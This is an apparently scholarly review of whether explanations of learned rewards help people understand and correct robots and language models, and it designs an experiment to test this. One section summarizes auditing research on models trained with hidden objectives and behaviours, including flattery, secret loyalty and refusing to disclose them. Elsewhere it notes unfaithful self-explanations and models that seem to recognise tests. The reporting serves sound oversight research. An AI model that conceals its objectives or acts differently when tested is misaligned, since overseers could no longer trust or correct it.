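The robot that adopted people's weights earned more trust than the other two (p ≤ 0.003). Learning the weights without acting on them had almost no effect. Participants never saw the learned weights. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), a chapter on the same 24 people, reports that nobody told them which version they were working with. They could only notice that the advice suited them better. Performance, scored by each participant's own stated priorities, didn't differ significantly, probably because people had enough information to decide well without the robot.

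The gain disappeared in an experiment with 30 other people, where the robot started from weights estimated from earlier participants. Average trust was between 0.71 and 0.73 for all three versions. People were less willing to rely on the adaptive robot than on the one that assumed shared weights (3.70 against 4.34 on a 7-point scale, p = 0.012). Bhat, Shi and colleagues suspect that its small adjustments made it seem unpredictable. Telling people why the advice had changed might have helped, but neither experiment included such a message.

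A robot can fail to earn a person's trust even when their priorities match perfectly. In simulations for the chapter, a simulated person ended up with low trust in the robot although both gave health almost all the weight. The robot planned for the danger it expected, but the person judged each piece of advice by what happened, so every armoured entry into an empty building counted against the robot. The simulations also suggest that mismatched weights damage trust mainly when threats are common. The experiment with people can't confirm this because it used only one level of threat.

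### From a target to a reward

The display in the 2026 study named one object from a short list. The owner of a coffee robot can see at a glance whether "cup" is what she wants, and if it isn't, she can correct the robot with the joystick she is already holding. A reward weight of −2 for the laptop is harder to judge, because whether it is wrong depends on the other features and their weights. To correct it, she would have to think of a demonstration that shows how the right weight differs from the wrong one.

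The robot's guess is also temporary because it depends on where the hand is and where she is steering. Once she has put the cup down, the robot retains nothing about her preferences. The higher match shows that she and the robot coordinated better during the task, but a learned reward has to guide the robot later, when she may not be there to steer.

The researchers assigned the goals, which let them score every guess but meant participants could not change their goals. At home, someone who wanted something else might see a box around the glass and settle for it. The robot's inferred goal would then match the person's more closely because the person had changed theirs, which is the kind of influence that concerns Kanwal and Tran.

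Participants also knew which condition they were in. They may have steered more deliberately because they expected the robot to show its guess, and their trust ratings are especially susceptible to such expectations. The study could not hide the display from participants, but it could have included a control condition that showed the same tablet picture without the box. That would also have separated the effect of showing the guess from any benefit of a second view of the table, although the spoken displays improved the match without a picture.

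## Describing what a language model was trained to prefer

A robot in shared control chooses from a short list of objects, but people can ask a language model about almost anything, and nobody lists the relevant features in advance. Reading the model's answers corresponds to watching a robot act, while reading a written account of what the model's training rewarded corresponds to getting an explicit reward explanation.

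### Learning a reward from pairs of answers

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a neural network that scores each answer. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model learns scores that make their choices likely, using the same kind of rule that REVEALE's agents applied to ranked trajectories. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that people pick A is 73%. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

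Suppose a woman asks how long to boil an egg and gets two answers. One is "nine minutes". The other gives the same time in a bulleted list, adds some tips and has a warmer tone. If she picks the second, she may have wanted the tips, but her choice also fits a preference for length, bullets or warmth. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) points out that people resolve such ambiguity without noticing. If a student chooses Brown University over Penn State, we assume that small classes mattered and that alphabetical order didn't. A standard preference model instead treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason for the choice.

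The robot arm in Merker and colleagues' study had four named features, while the software that Wojtowicz and colleagues used represents each option with 4,096 unnamed numbers. Twenty choices are too few to determine most of the weights on those numbers, and because the numbers have no names, a reader would learn nothing even from a complete list of the weights.

A verbal explanation can describe the choices people made, the reward model trained on those choices, or the language model trained with that reward model. The reward model may learn a pattern that those people never intended, and the language model may not learn everything the reward model scores highly. Many of the readable summaries produced so far describe the choices, so they are more direct evidence of what a reward model could have learned than of what it did learn.

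### Principles that reproduce the choices

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) looks for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce people's choices. The name refers to constitutional AI, in which developers write the principles first and a language model judges answers by them.

The method gives a language model one pair of answers at a time, along with which answer was chosen, and asks for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. For each pair, a language model then uses each remaining principle to vote for one of the answers, or marks the principle as irrelevant. The method drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs or don't help to reproduce the choices. It ranks the rest by their correct votes minus their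 incorrect ones, and the top few become the constitution.

Findeis and colleagues tested constitutions on pairs not used to write them. Because GPT-4o agreed with most of the ordinary choices even without a constitution, testing on those choices was uninformative. The researchers therefore also reversed every choice, so that a constitution had to describe the opposite of what the language model would normally prefer. With 65 pairs for writing the constitution and 65 for testing it, GPT-4o reproduced 66% of the reversed choices, compared with 27% without one. With 324 pairs for each step, the figures were 61% and 34%.

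An older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did no better than chance on the reversed choices when given the same constitutions. So whether a constitution is informative depends on who uses it. The researchers measured how well language models could use the constitutions, and a person might do better or worse.

Some of the principles expose preferences that a developer might not want. In two large collections of choices, the principle to select an "overly lengthy" answer agreed with 57% and 58% of the choices to which it applied. That is better than chance, but it doesn't show that people wanted length. Findeis and colleagues stress that their principles only correlate with the choices and that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well. If the longer answers usually contain more tips, "prefer longer answers" and "prefer more tips" will reproduce nearly the same choices, but only a reward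 model that has learned to favour length rather than tips will also reward padding.

### Features of the difference between two answers

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) first look for ways the two answers in each pair differ, then test which differences predict people's choices. Their software turns each answer into a list of numbers and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that represents data using only a few features at a time, then describes each difference with about four of 32 features.

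A language model then looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in a few words. Another language model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the resulting labels correlate significantly with the feature. Finally, they estimate how much each feature affects the choice:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the strength of the feature, ℓ is the difference in length between the answers, and σ converts the total into a probability. Including ℓ keeps the method from crediting a feature with an effect that comes from length alone. The researchers applied the method to seven datasets and found effects such as these:

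| Dataset | Feature of an answer | Change in how often it wins |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14% |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10% |

The features predict people's choices with an average score of 0.672, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the same kind of data scores 0.766. Movva and colleagues calculate that the features capture about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. But these predictions use the features' numerical values, and someone who reads only the descriptions doesn't have those. The researchers acknowledge that a short description rarely captures everything that activates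 a feature.

The sustainability result shows how a reader could misunderstand an accurate description. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A reader who saw only the description might instead conclude that the people who made the choices didn't care about the environment, though three quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model that learned from these choices might penalise irrelevant remarks, or it might penalise any mention of sustainability, even when a user asks about it. The description fits both, just as braking for a person with dogs fits several rewards in REVEALE's example.

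The researchers compared their features with the reasons some people had written for their choices in Community Alignment. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that 60.4% of these reasons matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for inactive features. Three outside machine-learning researchers also reviewed 47 features that predicted choices, and rated all 47 as interpretable and 41 as helpful. No one in either check was asked to predict what a reward model would favour or to correct it.

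### Correcting a reward after reading about it

After reading that LMArena users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of harmful answers, Movva and colleagues tried to correct this by reversing the choice in up to 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and retraining a reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions of a standard benchmark rose from 8.9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2%. Its accuracy on other questions didn't change significantly.

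Here a readable account led to a change in the learned reward, which most of the robot experiments do not show. The account also identified the individual pairs behind the problem, whereas someone who only reads a model's answers may notice that it complies with harmful requests but still has to find the cause. However, the method's inventors made the correction themselves, and nobody compared them with developers who had read only the answers. The correction also moved the reward away from what LMArena users had chosen and towards what the researchers considered safe, so whether alignment improved depends on whose intentions it is measured against.

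Other researchers make the reward readable. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) replaces the network's learned weights with written criteria, such as factual accuracy, which a language model uses to judge answers. With criteria drawn from 70 pairs, its judge scored 80.91% on a benchmark where a reward model trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.20%. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) gives each written criterion an adjustable weight, like the coffee robot's. Because the written criteria are part of the reward, the reward can't diverge from its description in the usual way, but a language model still has to interpret a word like "accuracy" and may do so differently from the person who reads it.

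Rewriting the criteria doesn't always correct the behaviour either. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a strong language model stands in for a human expert and writes a grading guide for a weaker model that supplies the reward. In one setting, this recovered up to 35% of the performance gap. In another, repeatedly revising the guide did no better than training with the original grading prompt. As with REVEALE's simulated tester, the results don't show whether human experts would write better guides.

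### People who edit the stated inferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran the closest experiment with human participants. They asked a language model why someone might choose each option, condensed the reasons into ten named dimensions, and found the direction in the 4,096 numbers that corresponds to each dimension. The dimensions include emotional depth and humour for films, and privacy and tradition for moral dilemmas.

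The researchers recruited 450 people to judge dilemmas and 449 others to choose films. Everyone made 20 choices between two options. One group in each experiment did nothing else. In the other groups, the screen also showed three inferences that the model would draw from each choice, for example that the participant loves emotional depth. Some participants could confirm or remove each inference, while others could move it along a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". The researchers then found the weights θ that minimise

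misfit to the choices + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

where θ̄ contains the weights that the participant's edits imply and μ controls how strongly the edits count. The λ term keeps the weights small. The comparison model uses the same person's choices and the same ten dimensions but sets μ to zero, so it ignores the edits.

| How participants edited the inferences | Accuracy, dilemmas | Accuracy, films | Preference for edited summary, dilemmas | Preference for edited summary, films |
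|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or removed them | +4.5 | −0.7 (n.s.) | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Moved them along the scale | +2.3 | +2.6 | +0.64 | +1.37 |

The accuracy columns show the percentage-point change in the model's accuracy at predicting choices it had not learned from. The edits improved the learned preferences in three of the four cases and appeared to help most when the model had seen few choices. The participants also used their own preferences, whereas researchers in most of the robot experiments told people what to want.

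The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading the inferences. A participant who edited three inferences after each of 20 choices gave the model 60 extra answers, which would be informative even if the screen had shown no inferences. A group that filled in the same scale without seeing the model's proposals would show whether those proposals helped. Participants also edited what the model would infer from a single choice, not its accumulated weights, so they could approve every step without seeing the total. No group corrected the model after watching its predictions.

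The last two columns come from a different test, in which participants compared two summaries of their preferences, one that used their edits and one that ignored those edits. Positive numbers mean they preferred the summary that used their edits. In the film experiment, people who could only confirm or remove inferences clearly preferred that summary, even though their edits had not made the predictions more accurate. Approval of a summary is therefore poor evidence that it is right.

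Films and dilemmas are also easier to describe than a language model's answers. When Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their method to such answers, without human participants, 15 named dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between them, compared with about 15% for ten dimensions in both films and dilemmas. No study published by October 2026 appears to have compared people who correct a language model after reading an account of its learned preferences with people who do so after reading only its answers.

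### What investigators could find with more access

"Auditing language models for hidden objectives" (2025) is sometimes taken as evidence on this question. Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a language model to do whatever it had learned reward models score highly, including things users wouldn't want. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing this. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data identified the objective. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed to identify it.

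The result suggests that skilled people looking for a model's objective can fail to find it from the model's answers alone. But the successful teams worked out the objective themselves from more evidence, without receiving an explanation. A team given a written account of the objective would instead have had to decide whether to believe it. With only four teams, differences in skill and strategy could also explain part of the result.

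*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned the exercise into a benchmark with 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. Another language model investigates and can make ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in roughly a third of its attempts through ordinary conversation alone, and in more than half with the best tools, which used an additional language model to write many varied prompts and collected the investigated model's responses.

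Tools that examine the target's internal workings helped with some models but did worse overall than varied prompts. So seeing more behaviour can help at least as much as access to the internals if someone chooses the situations well, as Huang and colleagues tried to do for drivers. But the advantage of varied prompts mostly disappeared for models that the researchers had trained on examples of the behaviour and then trained most strongly against disclosing it.

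Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce accurate clues without helping the investigator. The investigator used some tools too rarely, couldn't always separate clues from noise, and sometimes failed to turn good evidence into a hypothesis.

### When the model explains itself

Unlike a robot arm, a language model can explain its own behaviour when asked. The explanation will usually be fluent, but it may not be faithful, meaning that it may not describe what actually drives the behaviour. The models in AuditBench are an extreme case, since the researchers trained them not to reveal what they had learned. A model can also give a wrong explanation without that training.

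Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested accounts of a model's learned preferences against weights they had set themselves. They invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chooses between flats. Each character has random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height. The researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on 50 choices by each character, but never included the weights in the training data.

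They then inferred the weights each model used from thousands of new choices, and asked the model in separate conversations to state its weights. GPT-4o's stated weights correlated at 0.54 with those it used. The correlation was only 0.10 for the original model, which had not learned the characters' choices, so common sense can't explain the result. Further training on correct statements for half of the characters raised the correlation for the other half to 0.74. The smaller model gave similar results.

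These statements are the closest equivalent to a robot that states its reward weights, and they are partly right. A correlation of 0.54 means the stated weights account for about 29% of the variation in the actual ones, and a correlation of 0.74 means they account for about 55%. Someone who relied on one of these statements would learn something about the model's overall priorities but could easily be wrong about a particular attribute.

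Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured whether explanations help to predict what a model will do next. A language model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Five other models then predict its answer to a similar question that differs in one or two details. They predict once with only the original question and answer, and once with the explanation as well. The design therefore measures what an explanation adds to visible behaviour. The researchers express the gain as a share of the largest possible improvement:

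gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it, the gain is 0.04/0.20, or 20% of the possible improvement. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, equivalent to gains of 11% to 37%.

Much of this benefit didn't depend on the model explaining itself. When the researchers substituted an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer, the average gain for the GPT-5 models fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. The differences for the other model families were smaller. Self-explanations seem to contain some information that an outsider lacks, but most of their value comes from giving sensible reasons for the answer. The predictors had also seen only one earlier answer, which is a weak test of learning from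 behavior, just as a single rollout is a weak test of watching a robot. Several well-chosen answers might have helped them as much as the explanation did.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue towards four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although someone who had read its first explanation would reasonably have expected it to continue.

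The predictors in this experiment were language models. Hong and Roth (2026) gave people a similar task in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asking them to predict a model's answer to a follow-up question with and without the model's explanation. Mayne and colleagues describe Hong and Roth's results as positive. Both studies test whether an observer can predict the model, and nobody in either study uses the explanation to correct the model.

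### Checking an account against behaviour

An account of what a model prefers is testable if it implies different behaviour from a rival account. Suppose a developer reads that her reward model favours useful tips, but she suspects that it really favours length. She can take the short answer about the egg, pad it with sentences that add nothing, and score both versions. If padding raises the score, the account is at least incomplete. This test is easy with a reward model because she can score any answer. With a language model, she would need to ask the same question repeatedly because the answer may change each time.

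The choice of test cases affects how an explanation is judged. Mayne and colleagues argue that changing only one detail of the original question misses how details interact, while a very different question tests something other than the explanation. For example, a model may explain its answer that a hummingbird outweighs a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether it would also say that a pea weighs the same as a banknote, a reader needs to know what weight it would give for a banknote. Their own test questions came from real datasets and differed from the original in at most two details.

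Retraining provides a more direct check. When Movva and colleagues reversed the choices linked to refusals and retrained, the safety score jumped. This is evidence that their description had identified something that affected the learned reward, not just a pattern that accompanied it.

There is no agreed test of faithfulness. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions about the same kind of explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests don't suit models' explanations of themselves, partly because asking for an explanation may change the decision. Plunkett and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting choices and stated weights in separate conversations.

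A good average score doesn't show how accurate an account will be where an error would do the most harm. Mayne and colleagues caution that their measure can't provide worst-case guarantees, and that they don't know how far results from ordinary questions apply to a model that is trying to hide its reasoning. They also saw occasional signs that a model had recognised the test, in which case its answers may differ from those it gives users.

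## What the cases share and which experiment would decide

Even an accurate explanation of a learned reward adds little for someone who has already seen enough of the agent's behaviour to infer the reward. To measure what the explanation adds, an experiment has to compare people who watch the agent and get the explanation with people who only watch. Few experiments do this, and apparently none does it while people are teaching an agent their own preferences.

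### Adding weights to well-chosen rollouts

Lee (2024), in *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, came close to running the deciding experiment. Three groups of 68 people learned about an agent's reward in two small grid games, knowing from the start which features affected the reward. The first group saw the numerical weights. The second saw rollouts that software had chosen to reveal the weights, and also got practice questions, feedback, and further rollouts after a wrong answer. The third got everything the other two groups did. Everyone then predicted the agent's path in six new layouts.

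| | Weights only | Chosen rollouts with practice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret in the delivery game | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Regret in the skateboard game | 1.07 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Self-rated understanding, from 1 to 5 | 4.21 | 3.65 | 4.19 |

Regret here is the reward a participant's path loses compared with the agent's best path. Across both games, adding the weights to the rollouts lowered regret from 0.24 to 0.22, which was not a significant difference. But the weights did raise people's ratings of their own understanding (p < 0.001), so a study that relied on those ratings would have reported a benefit that did not appear in their predictions.

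The weights may have added little because participants had little left to learn. The software kept teaching people who answered the practice questions wrong, and one participant who got both the weights and the rollouts said of a rollout, "I already knew to avoid the yellow square." Groups of 68 are also too small to reliably detect a difference much below half a standard deviation.

People who saw only the weights made much worse predictions than the other two groups, whereas stating the weights had worked best in Sanneman and Shah's experiments. Lee suggests that weights alone become less adequate as a task gets more complex. In the skateboard game, for example, people have to judge whether the later benefit of a skateboard justifies the detour to fetch it. But the weights-only group also took the test without any practice, which may explain its poor results more than the weights do. *Machine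 Teaching of Collaborative Policies for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern. In its pilot, people with a sheet of reward values were the least accurate at naming a team's strategy, but each group had only three people.

### The cases side by side

Most of the experiments differ from one another in several ways at once:

| Study | What people saw | Group with behaviour only | Could people correct the agent? | Whose values | Outcome measured |
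|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmud and colleagues | Feature attributions, judged by a simulated person | No | Yes | Researchers' | Agent's behaviour |
| Sanneman and Shah | Stated rewards or selected behaviour | Selected behaviour only | No | Researchers' | Reward understanding |
| Anderson and colleagues | A game, with or without reward bars and saliency maps | Yes | No | Researchers' | Reward understanding |
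| Septon and colleagues | Videos, or still images with reward bars | Yes | No | Researchers' | Reward understanding |
| Lee | Weights, chosen rollouts or both | Yes, with practice | No | Researchers' | Reward understanding |
| Yuan and colleagues | Planned routes and movement, with or without reasons | Yes | Yes | Assigned to participants | Reward alignment and understanding |
| *Robots That Know What to Ask* | Nothing, one rollout or the name of a feature | Yes | Yes | Assigned to participants | Agent's behaviour |
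| Belsare and colleagues | An arm's movement, with or without its inferred goal | Yes | Yes | Assigned to participants | Match between inferred and intended goal |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues | Inferences from their own choices, or nothing | No | Yes | Participants' own | Reward alignment |

Yuan and colleagues and Belsare and colleagues provide the best evidence for explaining. In both experiments, participants saw the robots move and could respond in every condition, but only some conditions included a message. The message improved the robots' inferences in both studies. But neither study tested whether the robots then acted better in a new situation, and the researchers assigned the participants' goals. Wojtowicz and colleagues let people use their own preferences, but no one in that study watched the model act.

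An explanation also seems to help more when the behaviour reveals less. A message helped when a robot arm's efficient movement towards one of several nearby objects made its goal hard to guess. It added little to rollouts that Lee's software had selected as revealing. This comparison is loose because the two studies measured different things. Septon and colleagues' results don't settle whether well-chosen scenes can replace reward bars.

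### Three ways an explanation could help

An owner who learns that her robot gives the laptop a weight of 0 understands the reward better. She knows not to leave the robot alone near a laptop, which is useful even if she never teaches it again.

An explanation can also change how a person teaches an agent, even if the person learns little about its reward. Yuan and colleagues' commanders may have given better answers just because the messages described what each route would achieve. Similarly, a robot that asks its owner to put a laptop on the desk gets the demonstration it needs, even if the owner never finds out why it asked.

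Finally, the message can justify changing how the learning algorithm interprets the same demonstrations. In the robot-arm study, for example, the robot assumed that people had focused on the feature it named.

Researchers can separate better teaching from a better interpretation by running everyone's demonstrations through two learning rules. Let A(D, L) be the alignment that results from demonstrations D under rule L. D₁ comes from people who received an explanation and D₀ from people who did not. L₀ treats all demonstrations alike, and L₁ assumes that people focused on the feature the message named. The total benefit is then

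A(D₁, L₁) − A(D₀, L₀) = [A(D₁, L₀) − A(D₀, L₀)] + [A(D₁, L₁) − A(D₁, L₀)]

The left bracket is the gain from better teaching, and the right bracket is the gain from the new rule. In the robot-arm study, these gains are −0.001 and 0.038 for explanations compared with rollouts. The gain from the rule may still depend on the message, because the message justifies the rule's assumption.

Separating better understanding from better teaching is harder. A correlation between the two wouldn't show that understanding improves teaching, since people who are good at working out what a robot has learned may be good teachers anyway. A more direct test is to ask one group to show the robot what to do near a laptop without telling them what it has learned. If they teach as well as people who know that the weight is 0, knowing the weight made no difference to teaching.

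Measuring understanding also takes more than one test. In an earlier experiment with the same two games, Lee asked participants at the end to guess the weights. The group that learned from chosen rollouts with practice made the most accurate predictions, yet only 40 of its 68 members got the signs of the weights right in the delivery game, and only 37 did in the skateboard game. Many people could therefore predict the agent's behavior fairly well without being able to say which features raised its reward and which lowered it.

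### Information, time, attention and learning rules

A message about a reward usually contains extra information. A list of weights, for example, also shows which features the robot has, which someone who only watches has to work out. Lee removed this difference by telling everyone the features first. That is right for a study of what the weights add, but an owner at home starts without a list of features. Learning that her robot has no laptop feature may be the most useful thing she gets from an explanation. A study of home robots should therefore keep the difference and report its effect as part of the benefit of explaining.

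Reading explanations also takes time. In Yuan and colleagues' study, people with full explanations played for about ten minutes longer. If researchers give both groups the same total time, people without an explanation can watch more rollouts, as an owner might do with those minutes. If both groups see the same rollouts, the group without an explanation needs something to fill the spare time that doesn't reveal the reward.

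Some messages also direct people's attention, as the request to focus on one feature did in the robot-arm study. *Robots That Know What to Ask* acknowledges in its appendix that the amount and specificity of the language differed between conditions. The researchers also told all participants beforehand that the robot was "bad at this task", so people probably looked for mistakes more actively than an owner who trusts her robot would.

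The last confound, which affects the robot-arm study and the final experiment by Hoegerman and colleagues, is that the learning rule changes along with the message. Belsare and colleagues avoided this by using the same controller in every condition.

### Approving a wrong reward

Explanations can help people judge a learned reward, but they can also simply persuade people to approve it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found this persuasive effect with AI advice. In their studies, 1,626 people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test, while an AI system recommended answers. The researchers chose questions on which the system was about as accurate as the participants.

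Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong. This often made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy hardly changed compared with seeing only the system's answer and confidence.

Earlier studies found that explanations improved people's accuracy, but Bansal and colleagues point out that the AI systems in those studies were more accurate than the people. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the system alone 87.0%, and people with the system's help 74.6%. Anything that makes people agree with such a system more often will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them tell good advice from bad.

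The same thing could happen with a learned reward. Suppose a robot has the right weight for eight features out of ten, and its owner approves 80% of right and wrong weights alike. Her judgement is then correct for 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the weights. If an explanation raises her approval rate to 90% for both, her accuracy rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, even though she now catches only 10% of the wrong weights instead of 20%. Researchers should therefore report approval of right and wrong weights separately.

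Explanations that also show the evidence against a conclusion might reduce the problem. In a pilot study with 50 people in each group, Bansal and colleagues highlighted the words that most influenced a system's judgement of a beer review. This increased people's reliance on the system, but the increase was smaller when they also highlighted the words that supported the opposite judgement. A robot could similarly report that laptop weights of 0 and −5 fit its owner's demonstrations equally well. It is uncertain whether this would work for rewards, since someone teaching a robot has more reason to look for errors than someone answering questions with an AI system's help.

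### Who moved towards whom

A robot and its owner can also come to agree because the owner has changed her mind. Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes (2019), in *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, designed a robot to change people's understanding. The robot already has the true reward, and it treats a person's mistakes as a sign that she is missing part of it. It works out how someone with each possible gap would act and finds the best match for her behavior. It then tells her the one missing piece of the reward that would improve her result most.

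Twenty-six people each worked with a robot to fill a 6 × 6 grid with coloured blocks. Blocks of the same colour could not touch or share a row. When a participant was about to make the puzzle unsolvable, the robot warned her that the move would lead to failure. It also told half of the people it warned which rule they would end up breaking. Games ended in failure for eight of the ten people who heard only the warning and for two of the ten who also heard the reason. Tabrez and colleagues had not expected this difference, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02 by Fisher's exact test).

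The reasons may not have taught people much about the reward, because everyone had learned both rules before the game. Several participants who heard only the warning said they hadn't trusted it or couldn't see what was wrong with their move. So the reasons seem to have worked largely by persuading people to take correct advice. This helped because the robot knew every solution to the puzzle, but a robot with a wrong reward could persuade people just as effectively.

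When an owner teaches a robot what she wants, she is the one who knows the right answer, so it matters whether the robot's weights changed or hers did. Suppose she starts with a laptop weight of −5 and the robot starts with 0. After an explanation and some teaching, she gives her weight as −3 and the robot has learned −1. The gap has shrunk from 5 to 2, but the robot's weight changed by only 1 and hers changed by 2. Researchers who asked for her preferences only at the end would find that the robot's weight was wrong by 2, although it is wrong by 4 compared with what she originally wanted.

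A study therefore has to measure each person's own reward before and after the explanation, and score the learned reward against both. Some of the change will have other causes, because teaching the robot makes people think about what they want, and people who give an extreme first answer tend to give a more moderate second one. Both also happen in the group that only watches, so the effect of the explanation is the difference in change between the groups. Researchers could ask again a week later, without the robot, to find out whether the change lasts. They should also ask people for their reasons, to distinguish an owner who has thought of a good argument for her new preference from one who has just deferred to the robot.

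### A study that would separate the effects

Each participant would teach a simulated coffee robot her own preferences. She would first choose between pairs of routes so that the researchers can estimate her reward. Then she would demonstrate the task on desks without a laptop. This leaves the robot's laptop weight at 0 for everyone, which gives the robot a known error without telling participants what to want. After her group's feedback, she would give a fixed number of further demonstrations on desks she sets up herself, so that she can add a laptop if she has spotted the error.

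*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) disguised the objects in its games as coloured shapes so that people couldn't guess the weights from everyday knowledge. This study can't do the same because it needs objects that people have real preferences about, so some participants will assume that the robot's weights match their own preferences. The study can detect this by including weights the robot has right as well as the one it has wrong.

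The core of the study independently varies whether people see rollouts and whether they receive an explanation of the reward. The invented scores below measure how well the robot's routes on new desks match what each participant wanted at the start, from 0 for the worst possible routes to 1 for the best.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No rollouts | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Rollouts | 0.65 | 0.75 |

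The main estimate is alignment with both the explanation and rollouts minus alignment with rollouts alone, here 0.75 − 0.65 = 0.10. Without rollouts, the explanation adds 0.20. The interaction is the difference between these gains, −0.10, which means the explanation partly repeats what people could have learned by watching. A study without the "rollouts only" group would report the gain of 0.20, twice what an owner who can watch her robot would get.

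Three further groups would deal with the remaining doubts:

| Additional group | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Well-chosen rollouts without an explanation | Whether better scenes can replace the explanation |
| Ordinary rollouts with an equally long message that doesn't concern the reward | Whether reading time or contact with the robot causes the gain |
| Ordinary rollouts with an incorrect explanation | Whether people notice the error or adopt it |

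Software could choose the rollouts with a method like Lee's, leaving out the practice questions unless every group gets them. The incorrect explanation might give the robot's laptop weight as −8 when it is 0. This stands in for any explanation that isn't faithful to what the robot has learned. It is also a good test of influence, because participants who move their own weight towards −8 are adopting a number the robot never had. The researchers would have to tell these participants the truth afterwards.

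The results will depend on how often ordinary rollouts expose the error. If one desk in ten has a laptop in the way, someone who watches eight rollouts has a 57% chance of seeing the robot carry coffee over a laptop. With 20 rollouts, the chance is 88%. Researchers could make an explanation look almost essential or nearly useless by choosing the number of rollouts, so they should base it on how many an owner would see, or test several numbers.

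The learning rule should be the same in every group and treat all demonstrations alike. If participants finish teaching before the robot learns anything new, the researchers can later run the same demonstrations through other rules without recruiting more participants. If teaching happened in rounds, a different rule would change what the robot explained next, so each rule would need its own participants.

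On some of the new desks, avoiding the laptop should take a longer detour than in any demonstration. Otherwise a robot with a laptop weight of −1.1 could do as well as one with −5. The researchers should also compare the weights directly and ask participants both to state the robot's weights and to predict its routes.

Explaining the reward adds something beyond rollouts if people who get both teach the robot better than people who get rollouts and the unrelated message. If well-chosen rollouts work as well as the explanation, designers can choose between them based on cost. If the explanation improves alignment only when the researchers measure it against participants' final preferences, it has changed those preferences rather than the robot's reward. The study would also need the group that is only told to demonstrate near a laptop, to test whether naming the laptop would have been enough.

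### How many people it needs

For a comparison of two groups, the number of people in each is approximately

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. For half a standard deviation, this gives about 63 people per group. Yuan and colleagues' groups of 45 could detect differences of about 0.6 standard deviations with the same power.

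Detecting an interaction takes more people than detecting a difference between two groups, because an interaction combines four group averages, each with its own random error. The 2 in the formula becomes a 4, so detecting an interaction of half a standard deviation takes about 126 people in each of the four groups, or 504 in all. If the interaction is half that size, each group needs about 500 people.

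The study needs 693 participants, with 126 in each of the four main cells and 63 in each of the three additional groups. About one in six of Huang and colleagues' participants failed an attention check. At that rate, the researchers would have to recruit about 830 people. They should fix the exclusion rules in advance and not base them on the alignment scores.

A team that wants only the main estimate can keep only the "rollouts" and "rollouts with explanation" groups and recruit 126 people in total. Adjusting for how well each robot matched its teacher before the feedback could reduce the number needed. If that starting score has a correlation of 0.6 with the final one, about 40 people per group are enough. This study could show that adding an explanation helps, but not whether the content of the message is responsible or whether better rollouts would have had the same effect.

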